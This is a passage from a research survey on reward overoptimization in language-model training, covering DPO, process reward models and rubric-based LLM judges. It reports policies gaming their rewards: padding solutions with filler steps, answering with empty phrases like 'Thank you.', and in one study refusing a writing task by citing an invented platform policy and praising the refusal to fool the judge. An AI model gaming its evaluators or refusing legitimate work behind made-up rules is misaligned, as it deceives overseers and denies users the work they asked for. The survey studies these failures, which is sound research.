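Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the part of the loss that is supposed to hold the policy back. Let ρ = m/β, the difference between the two log ratios. While ρ is small, DPO's loss is approximately

log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8.

The middle term pushes the two responses apart, and the last term limits this. If the pairs came from the current policy, the last term would change the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. In DPO they come from a fixed dataset, so the last term restrains the policy only on responses that the reference policy tends to give. It also lowers the probability of the training responses in general, which shifts probability to other responses. In an example with four possible responses, the last term closely matched a KL penalty when β was large, but could work against it when β was small.

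To correct this, they multiplied each pair's loss by the same kind of importance weight that Ackermann and colleagues used for reward models, and capped the weight. At β = 0.01, the weighted policy settled about 30 nats from the reference policy and did not decline. This doesn't prove that the weights restored the KL penalty. The weights shrank as the policy became less likely to produce the pairs, so training nearly stopped, and stopping early would also have prevented a decline.

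An earlier method, from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), also avoided the decline in that test. The paper attributes overoptimization to drift away from the labeled data, and its method adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. That divergence is especially sensitive to rare responses, so the method's success fits the idea that unseen responses cause the harm.

### When preferred responses become less likely

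DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. Some developers add a second loss to prevent this because they assume a good policy should become more likely to give the preferred responses.

The preferred responses can become less likely even as the policy improves. Developers usually train the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its typical output. The average of log(π/π₀) over the reference policy's own output is zero when the two policies are identical and negative otherwise, so any change to the policy tends to make the preferred responses less likely on average. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the size of this fall and found the same hump, with win rates rising at first and then declining as the fall grew.

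Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a loss similar to SLiC's. They used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models. The best policies gave the preferred responses a moderate probability, and a parabola fitted the relationship between that probability and performance with about 25 percent less error than a straight line. Widening the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses didn't reliably improve performance, and under DPO and IPO the policies with very large gaps often got worse after 1,000 training steps.

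Adding a loss to maintain the probability of preferred responses had little effect on quality unless it changed that probability, and raising the probability too far could make the policy worse. But policies that kept the probability high did better on two tests of factual recall, so the best stopping point depends on whether developers want good open-ended answers or accurate recall.

### What counts as the proxy?

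Overoptimization in the strict sense requires a proxy reward, and Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is not well defined for methods without a reward model. The most natural proxy is the implicit reward, β log(π/π₀) plus a constant. It is a strange proxy because, leaving out the constant, its average over the policy's own responses is exactly β times the KL divergence from π₀, however good or bad those responses are. With β = 0.1, a policy that has moved 20 nats from π₀ has an average implicit reward of 2.

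The implicit reward rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference policy, even if its answers get no better. With this proxy, overoptimization in the strict sense means only that quality falls as KL divergence grows. A plot of win rate against KL divergence can show whether this happens, but the proxy–gold gap no longer has its usual meaning because the proxy changes along with the policy.

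Accuracy on preference pairs is a fixed measure of how often a policy's implicit reward ranks the pairs correctly, but it is a poor predictor of how well the policy writes. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between this accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak relationship for IPO, which came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that a policy can rank responses well and still write poor ones. They compared offline and online training on the same preference data, both with the IPO loss. Offline training learned directly from the pairs. Online training first fitted a separate preference model to them, then used that model to label new pairs of responses as the policy produced them. The offline policies ranked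 60 to 70 percent of the original pairs correctly and the online ones about half or fewer, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Neither kind ranked its own responses significantly better than chance, so the implicit reward gave almost no information about the quality of the policy's own answers.

### How far the parallel holds

Tang and colleagues' experiment is also the most direct comparison of training with and without an explicit model. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled four public datasets and judged the results, while the policies and the separate preference model had 770 million parameters. In both cases, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Online training reached a higher peak on every dataset, though the difference was small on two of them.

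Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training falls short only because its data lacks the right responses. They trained an offline policy on every pair from an online run, in shuffled order, but this barely helped on three of the four datasets. Training on pairs generated by the strongest online policy helped even less. The best offline data included at least one response from the reference policy in each pair. A policy seems to learn most from comparisons between responses it is currently likely to give. These results don't refute Rafailov and colleagues' explanation, because the offline policy could still drift to responses that the online policy never produced.

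An explicit model also learns preferences better from the same data. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained explicit and implicit models from the same starting point, and the explicit ones came closer to a gold model's preferences. When they flipped labels at random, the implicit model could memorize the flips but the explicit one could not. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly found that implicit models rely more on superficial features of the wording and do worse on unfamiliar data.

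But an explicit reward model can do more damage when its labels are bad. Zhang and colleagues compared DPO with iterative DPO, in which an explicit model picks the best and worst of several new responses in each of three rounds. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each 2.8-billion-parameter policy's answers to those of its starting model.

| Labels flipped at random | DPO | Iterative DPO after three rounds |
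|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 16.8% |

With 45 percent of the labels flipped, DPO learned almost nothing and performed about as well as its starting model. Iterative DPO fell to 24.4 percent after one round and kept falling, because each round trained the policy on more of the explicit reward model's mistakes.

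## Can reward models that grade each reasoning step be exploited?

The reward models discussed so far give a whole response a single score. A process reward model instead scores each step of a chain of reasoning, so a policy can earn credit for a good start even when its final answer is wrong. Policies can exploit these models too, sometimes within a few dozen updates.

This is unusually clear in mathematics because a program can compare each final answer with the known one. The gold reward is then exact and takes almost no compute, but it measures only whether the answer is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a model can earn full marks by guessing an answer and checking it, without deriving it.

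### From step scores to one reward

Developers usually train a process reward model to label steps as right or wrong. For PRM800K, a widely used dataset, human annotators judged solutions step by step, generally stopping at the first mistake. A cheaper method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and uses the success rate as that step's label.

The type of label affects how developers combine the scores. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last step's score when the reward model estimates the chance of eventual success, since that estimate should already reflect the earlier steps. It uses the lowest score when the reward model looks for the first error. Other researchers add or multiply the scores.

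Each rule favors a different kind of bad response. The first two rows below use step scores from *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Five sensible steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and three meaningless steps, each a single word or symbol, scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The scores for the mistake (0.20) and the empty remark (0.99) are invented.

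| Response | Sum | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sensible steps | 4.78 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| The same five, then three meaningless steps | 5.23 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| Five steps with a mistake in the third | 4.02 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| One empty remark | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The sum ranks the padded solution first, while the other three rules rank the empty remark first. Scoring by the last step also misses the mistake if the later scores don't reflect it.

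### Padding

Gao, Xu and colleagues used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics. Its reward combined a check of the final answer with the sum of the step scores. The policy's solutions grew longer and gained more steps, until some steps contained only a word or an emoji. The solution in the table was padded in this way and earned a total of 146. The final policy was less accurate than one trained on the answer check alone.

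A policy can exploit step-level rewards by padding its answers, even when the reward model grades every step correctly. *CAPO* (2025) found that when process rewards dominate training, the policy writes long runs of simple, correct steps. The same exploit appeared in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which rewarded a model for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

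One remedy is to reward the change a step makes. Gao, Xu and colleagues used the difference between adjacent step scores as the reward, so that most terms cancel when summed, and this stabilized training. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) also argues that step rewards should measure progress. A filler step that leaves the chance of success unchanged would then get no reward.

### Why taking the minimum helps

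In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) traced a different exploit to summing step scores. In standard RL, the credit for a step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Positive credit makes a step more likely, and negative credit makes it less likely. The table shows one response from their training, with three planning steps followed by six solving steps. The solution goes wrong at step 5.

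| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under a softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first mistake) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
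| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The reward model scored these steps sensibly, but training on the sum of the scores made planning more likely and solving less likely, so the policy learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

Under an exact minimum, every step up to the worst one (step 7) would get a credit of −0.70, and the last two steps would get zero. Cheng and colleagues used a softened version that gives low scores more weight. With either version, as with an answer check, good planning can't compensate for a failed solution. The minimum stays within the range of a single score, so adding steps can't raise it.

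They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with each rule and measured its average accuracy on five benchmarks. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 accuracy had dropped from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. With the minimum, the best version reached 49.3 percent, about the same as the 48.3 percent from training on the answer check alone, and it reached the same accuracy as that method on one benchmark in about 30 percent as many steps.

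Taking the minimum delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the process reward climbed while the share of correct answers fell sharply, which is overoptimization in the strict sense. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only process rewards. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. This kind of process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for such a remark cannot reflect that no solution follows.

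Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step encourages short answers. If each step of an honest attempt independently has a 95 percent chance of a high score, all ten steps of a solution score highly only about 60 percent of the time, while an answer consisting of one harmless remark scores highly 95 percent of the time.

A third exploit came from the baseline, the average reward that RL subtracts to measure whether a response did better than usual. When Cheng and colleagues calculated it per step, this penalized responses with more steps, and the policy learned to put its whole response into one long step. Calculating the baseline per token avoided the problem.

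They also gave the policy known answers for a tenth of the problems and process rewards for all of them. This run showed no such divergence and reached 53.3 percent. Most of its lead came from one test, on which it scored 82.5 percent and the other two methods scored 60 percent. On the other four tests, the three methods averaged within a point of each other.

Another run, which combined the answer check with doubled process rewards, collapsed at step 365 for a different reason. At step 361, the policy began producing long, repetitive responses that the checker marked as correct, and within five updates both accuracy and rewards had dropped sharply. This was not overoptimization in the strict sense, because the proxy reward fell too, but it shows that even an answer checker can reward the wrong behavior.

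### Fluent steps and wrong answers

A process reward model may also reward steps that only look like good reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues tested two open 7-billion-parameter models, Skywork and Qwen, on edited solutions. Some edits changed only the style and should have left the score unchanged, while others broke the logic and should have lowered it sharply. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

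| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question but not the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption into the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pair the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Skywork and Qwen models were rightly insensitive to changes of style, but neither reliably detected broken logic. False assumptions barely changed Skywork's scores, and Qwen still gave high scores to many solutions that answered a different question. Tiwari and colleagues also found that automated searches could construct meaningless text that raised some models' scores for flawed solutions.

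They then used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with process scores as the only reward. With a smaller Skywork model as the reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. With the Qwen model, where the reward was the lowest step score, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for the reward model to penalize.

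To see what the Skywork-trained policy had learned, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent. The remaining 57 percent reflects content that the reward model scored higher, which need not have been correct.

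Rephrasing ordinary solutions had hardly changed the scores, so that test gave little indication of how much style would affect them after optimization. The comparison is imperfect because the rephrasing test used a larger Skywork model.

The experiment is better evidence of a large proxy–gold gap than of a decline in accuracy. The policy solved almost none of the problems at the start, so its accuracy had little room to fall. One year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 3 to 4 percent is about one correct answer.

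### Overoptimization without adding up scores

The clearest rise and fall in gold reward occurred when the policy optimized each step's score separately. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. He had the starting policy attempt tasks 10,000 times and trained a process reward model to predict, for each action, how well the attempt would turn out. The gold reward was whether the policy completed the task.

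The success rate rose at first, but after 400 training steps it began to fall, from 82 to 70 percent. The process reward on validation tasks kept rising. The policy was maximizing the score of each action, not the total, so it could not have gained by padding with extra actions. The reward model must have overrated some actions.

Choudhury also trained an ensemble of reward models on different parts of the data, hoping to detect the problem. The scores from every model rose during training, so the ensemble did not help detect it. The models may have shared the same errors because they all learned from the same policy's attempts.

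Collecting new attempts and retraining the reward model raised success on unfamiliar tasks from 64.9 percent to 73.9, 85.8 and 88.1 percent over three rounds. The gains shrank by the third round, as they did in the four-round experiment with ordinary reward models.

### Selecting and searching with step scores

Process reward models are harder to exploit when they only choose among sampled responses than when they are used for RL training. Cheng and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each competition problem. The chosen answer was correct 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for majority voting and 42.4 percent for a single answer. Yet RL policies learned to exploit the same reward model. An answer like "Thank you." is probably so rare among ordinary samples that it seldom appears in best-of-n selection, while RL can make it steadily more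 common.

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that accuracy kept rising with n for process reward models trained on three different datasets. A model trained on mathematics even helped choose computer programs, raising a 7-billion-parameter policy's score on one benchmark from 81.1 to 86.0 percent with eight samples.

A reward model that accepts wrong solutions still limits the gain from best-of-n sampling. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyze a grader that either accepts or rejects each solution. Suppose 30 percent of a policy's solutions are correct, and the grader accepts all of these and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Best-of-n picks an accepted solution when there is one, so however many samples it draws, its accuracy can't exceed 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or 68 percent. If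 the grader instead rejected some correct solutions but never accepted a wrong one, accuracy would still approach 100 percent, though more slowly than with a perfect grader.

This theorem predicts a plateau, not a peak, because a grader with only two scores can't make accuracy rise and then fall.

Process reward models often accept wrong steps. One open model in their comparison accepted 95 percent of correct steps but 69 percent of incorrect ones. They attribute this to the training data, because 73 percent of the labeled steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14 percent of complete solutions are. A wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first mistake.

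Beam search uses step scores while the solution is still being written. It keeps the k best partial solutions, extends each in k ways and keeps the best k of the results. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, predict that this stops helping once the number of candidates exceeds

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²),

where Δ is the difference in quality between correct and incorrect candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the scoring noise. With Δ = 2.33σ, the limit is 16 candidates, or k = 4.

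The prediction assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many there are. If the share of correct candidates stays constant instead, a larger pool can't make a single round of selection worse, because independent normal noise alone can't produce a peak.

In their experiments with a process reward model, all three policies were most accurate at k = 4, the largest value their resources allowed, and gained 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 percentage points over k = 1. One policy's accuracy fell from 50.8 percent at k = 2 to 47.9 percent at k = 3, a drop smaller than the standard error of either figure, and then rose to 51.2 percent at k = 4. When they used the policies' confidence in the text as the score, accuracy stayed flat for one policy and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two.

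Stronger search can still produce the exploits seen in RL. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) found that search guided by a process reward model sometimes ended solutions with repetitive steps that added little information, or produced solutions of only one or two steps.

### Process rewards alongside answer checkers

Answer checking has become a standard training reward for mathematics and programming, according to the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025). But a policy learns nothing from it when every attempt fails. If a policy solves a problem 5 percent of the time, eight attempts will all fail 66 percent of the time. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 46 percent of the problems in one training set and 83 percent in a harder one.

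Researchers still use process rewards in 2026, but often let the answer checker overrule them. *VeriGate* uses step scores only on problems where every attempt fails. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on the product of its step scores alone solved 31 percent of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, against 71 percent with the answer check. Using the product only on problems where every attempt failed brought accuracy back to 71 percent. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, training on the product alone barely reduced accuracy, to 92.0 percent from 92.3 percent.

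A second process reward model exposed the smaller policy's exploit. On hard problems, the policy trained on the product scored 0.51 with the reward model used in training but only 0.03 with the second one. The policy trained with VeriGate's full method, which also credits each step for the steps that follow it, scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies still solved fewer than 2 percent of these problems, so closer agreement between the reward models did not mean more correct answers.

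Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the process reward model only to find the first mistake in a failed solution, and then reward the steps before it. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88 percent began with at least one correct step. In a test on 30 AIME problems, a policy that continued from the correct opening steps of its failed attempts solved 8 problems that it had failed on all 32 original attempts.

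Two other 2026 works give the final answer priority over process rewards. In a worked example from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a correct final answer earns full reward regardless of the step scores, and a failed solution that repeats early steps loses 0.3 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run with separate rewards for good reasoning habits, in which the total reward was still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy fell. The fix was to give those rewards only when the answer was correct. This removes the incentive to collect them on wrong answers, but also the partial credit that process rewards were meant to provide.

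Process rewards don't always help, even with an answer check. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried many designs on models of three sizes and found none effective. But *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that a model's written reasoning supports its answer or even influences it.

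## Are language-model judges and rubrics harder to exploit?

A program can check a mathematical answer, but not an essay or medical advice. For such tasks, developers increasingly use a language model as the judge and often give it a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Stronger judges narrow the proxy–gold gap, but policies still find responses that the judge overrates, and a rubric does not penalize them for losing qualities that it omits.

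### From one number to a list of criteria

*RightDiff* (2026) sorts these rewards into three families. A scalar reward model outputs one number per response, as the proxies of Gao and colleagues do. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that grades or compares responses without special training. A generative reward model is trained for this and writes out a judgment, often with its reasoning, before giving a verdict.

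With a rubric, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues use

reward = [sum of w × g over desired criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over undesired criteria] / sum of |w| over all criteria.

Here w is a criterion's weight, which is negative for undesired features, and g is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise.

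Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for listing warning signs, 2 for suggesting fluids and −2 for recommending a needless test. A response that only advises urgent care earns (5 + 2)/12, or 0.58. A response that lists warning signs and suggests fluids but never mentions urgent care earns (3 + 2 + 2)/12, also 0.58.

Researchers had reasons to expect both language-model judges and rubrics to resist exploitation. A scalar reward model learns whatever features preferred responses tend to share. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* points out that if many of them are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness everywhere. Reasoning lets a judge consider the particular response, and *Think-RM* (2025) says that generative reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses, which optimization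 produces. For rubrics, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that reducing a complex goal to a single score leaves room for shallow shortcuts, and that explicit criteria leave less room for them.

Reasoning helps on static tests, but not uniformly. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports more accurate judgments across many domains. In the comparisons collected by *Think Twice* (2025), however, models that wrote a critique first did not consistently beat scalar models, and reasoning models did so only above 14 billion parameters.

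Early results from training also favored checklists. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used DPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter model on preferences from several sources. Preferences from checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks, while those from two scalar reward models raised some scores and lowered others. In initial experiments, however, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

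### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that score responses directly with judges that reason first, using the same RL procedure. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and it scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges of both kinds to predict its scores, then optimized three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against them. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses, where 100 is perfect agreement.

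| Training judge | Agreement with gold | Gold reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score, 14B | 87.8 | Falls |
| Direct score with a rubric, 14B | 89.7 | Falls |
| Reasoning, trained by RL alone, 4B | 85.1 | Falls |
| Reasoning, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Most policies eventually earned nearly the maximum reward from the judge they trained against. The gold reward then fell with direct-scoring judges of every size, though it peaked higher and fell later with larger judges. Neither rubrics written by the gold judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

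The rising curves were misleading. The gold reward grew slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so Liu and colleagues read the responses. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, one trained model refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text. It then added a marker suggesting the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. All of the roughly 100 responses they inspected used this strategy. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick did not help.

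The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which graded the creative-writing part of the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard. The 8-billion-parameter policy won 89.6 percent of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the far larger DeepSeek-R1 won 89.2 percent. Gold reward no longer tracked true quality, which can happen whenever the gold and proxy models share errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. The same result could mean that the small judges inherited the gold judge's blind spots, since only judges trained on that reasoning led policies to produce responses that fooled it.

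Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they trained story-writing policies. Their Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than Answer-Only judges at every size, yet Answer-Only judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Policies trained with Thinking judges also lost more after the peak, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60 for Answer-Only judges. The two kinds of judge had different training procedures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Policies with high gold ratings could also write repetitively. In one setting, 94 percent of the best Answer-Only policy's stories began with the same line.

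In both experiments, the judges that did better worked the same way as the gold judge, which reasons first in Liu and colleagues' experiment and gives an immediate verdict in Raychev and colleagues'. Neither experiment used human ratings, so they don't show which kind of judge is harder to exploit. In *SHE* (2025), a study of shopping search, generative models gained slightly more than scalar ones (0.62 points against 0.27), but the study reported only final scores.

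### A weak and a strong rubric judge

Mahmoud and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and changed the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b. The gold standard was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Because the panel applied the same rubrics to the same responses, any gap between its reward and the training judge's came from the judges.

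Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Requiring unanimous rejection makes this a cautious estimate of wrongly awarded credit.

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
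| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward leveled off, but under the strong judge the two stayed close. The share of rejected credits can rise without responses getting worse, because a policy that has run out of real improvements will gain new credits mostly through the judge's mistakes.

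As a separate check, GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which come with physician-written rubrics. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level. The weak-judge run shows overoptimization in the strict sense, although each setting had only one run.

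The pattern barely depended on policy size. In medicine with the weak judge, the rejected share began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies did receive higher rewards from the panel, though.

The panel is fallible. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure that balances errors on passes and failures, about the level at which experts agree with one another. GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. This difference, which looks modest on ordinary responses, separated a run that peaked from one that did not. The paper also proposes the self-internalization gap, a stopping signal that uses the policy's own probabilities and needs no panel.

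### Credit for things the response never said

To learn why judges gave wrong credit, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain and classify 53,447 cases. The errors fell into three types of similar size:

- In 36.0 percent, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them.
- In 34.6 percent, the judge credited something the response had left unstated, such as a reason or a qualification.
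- In 29.4 percent, the response mentioned a related idea or the right general topic, but not the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and throughout training.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested for such errors by having GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 first removed everything that satisfied a particular criterion, so a judge relying on that content should have withdrawn the credit. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0 percent of the credits it had given the intact responses, and GPT-5.4-mini awarded 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 instead removed generic statements and kept the required content, the judges awarded 93.1 and 95.0 percent, respectively.

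In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ by region, but the judge credits it. RL compares responses to the same prompt, so this mistake removes the advantage of a response that does ask. In Fan and Yoon's training runs, the reward from each of these judges rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell.

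### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a decline to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added one bias at a time. Their gold reward was an ordinary judge's score, and their proxy reward was the same score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format.

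Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bias on two tasks, instruction following and medical conversation. In six of the eight runs, the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward fell or leveled off. In the other two, blessings in instruction following and the format in medical conversation, the policy did not exploit the bias. They suspect that it produced these features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them.

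The table shows when exploitation began in the six runs. The odds ratio is the odds of the feature appearing in successful responses divided by its odds in unsuccessful ones, measured over the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in successful responses.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
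| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical conversation | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical conversation | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical conversation | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the policy began exploiting a feature sooner if that feature already accompanied good responses. One explanation is that RL reinforces the feature along with the good behavior until it is common enough for the bonus to drive its further spread. The same order held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus, though six runs is a small sample. Once exploitation began, how quickly it spread depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. The required format spread most slowly, and when asked directly, the policy produced it only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

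The damage varied with the planted bias too. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with the word bias raised the score only to 44.4, and training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Wang and colleagues also built a detector for the onset of exploitation.

### Can a biased judge fake a decline?

A gap between proxy and gold reward might reflect the judges' biases instead of the policy's behavior. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Dropout* that the shape of the curves can rule out one such explanation. They trained policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The gold judge cost 20 times as much per token, which shows why developers train with weaker ones.

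For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, gold reward peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while proxy reward rose to 72 percent. The gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, gold reward fell 22 points from its peak by step 600. Gold reward for the smaller policies also declined after peaking.

If either judge adds the same constant to every score, its curve moves up or down but keeps the same slope, so this bias cannot make gold reward fall while proxy reward rises.

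This holds only if the bias is the same for every response. The rule for Wang and colleagues' bonus never changed, but the bonus applied only to responses with the chosen feature. The average bias was 0.5 times the share of responses with that feature, so it grew as the policy produced more of them. A gold judge could be biased in the opposite direction. If it unfairly penalized long responses, gold reward would fall as responses grew longer, even if their quality did not fall.

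Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out that the gold judge's errors change with the policy, so they also examined the responses. Late in training, every science response from the ordinary policy ran to the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports a real decline. When a random half of the criteria was left out at each step, the science score fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5, as one would expect if the policy had learned shortcuts for particular criteria.

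### Criteria nobody wrote down

Even a perfect judge can apply only the criteria it is given. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a rubric that checks whether a response names Paris as the capital of France. A response that names Paris but says it is in Asia earns full marks.

To test for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

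The rubrics' contents help explain the reversal. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria that check correctness or penalize unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the inclusion criteria and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the correctness and penalty criteria. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer can go wrong. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the policy with more penalties.

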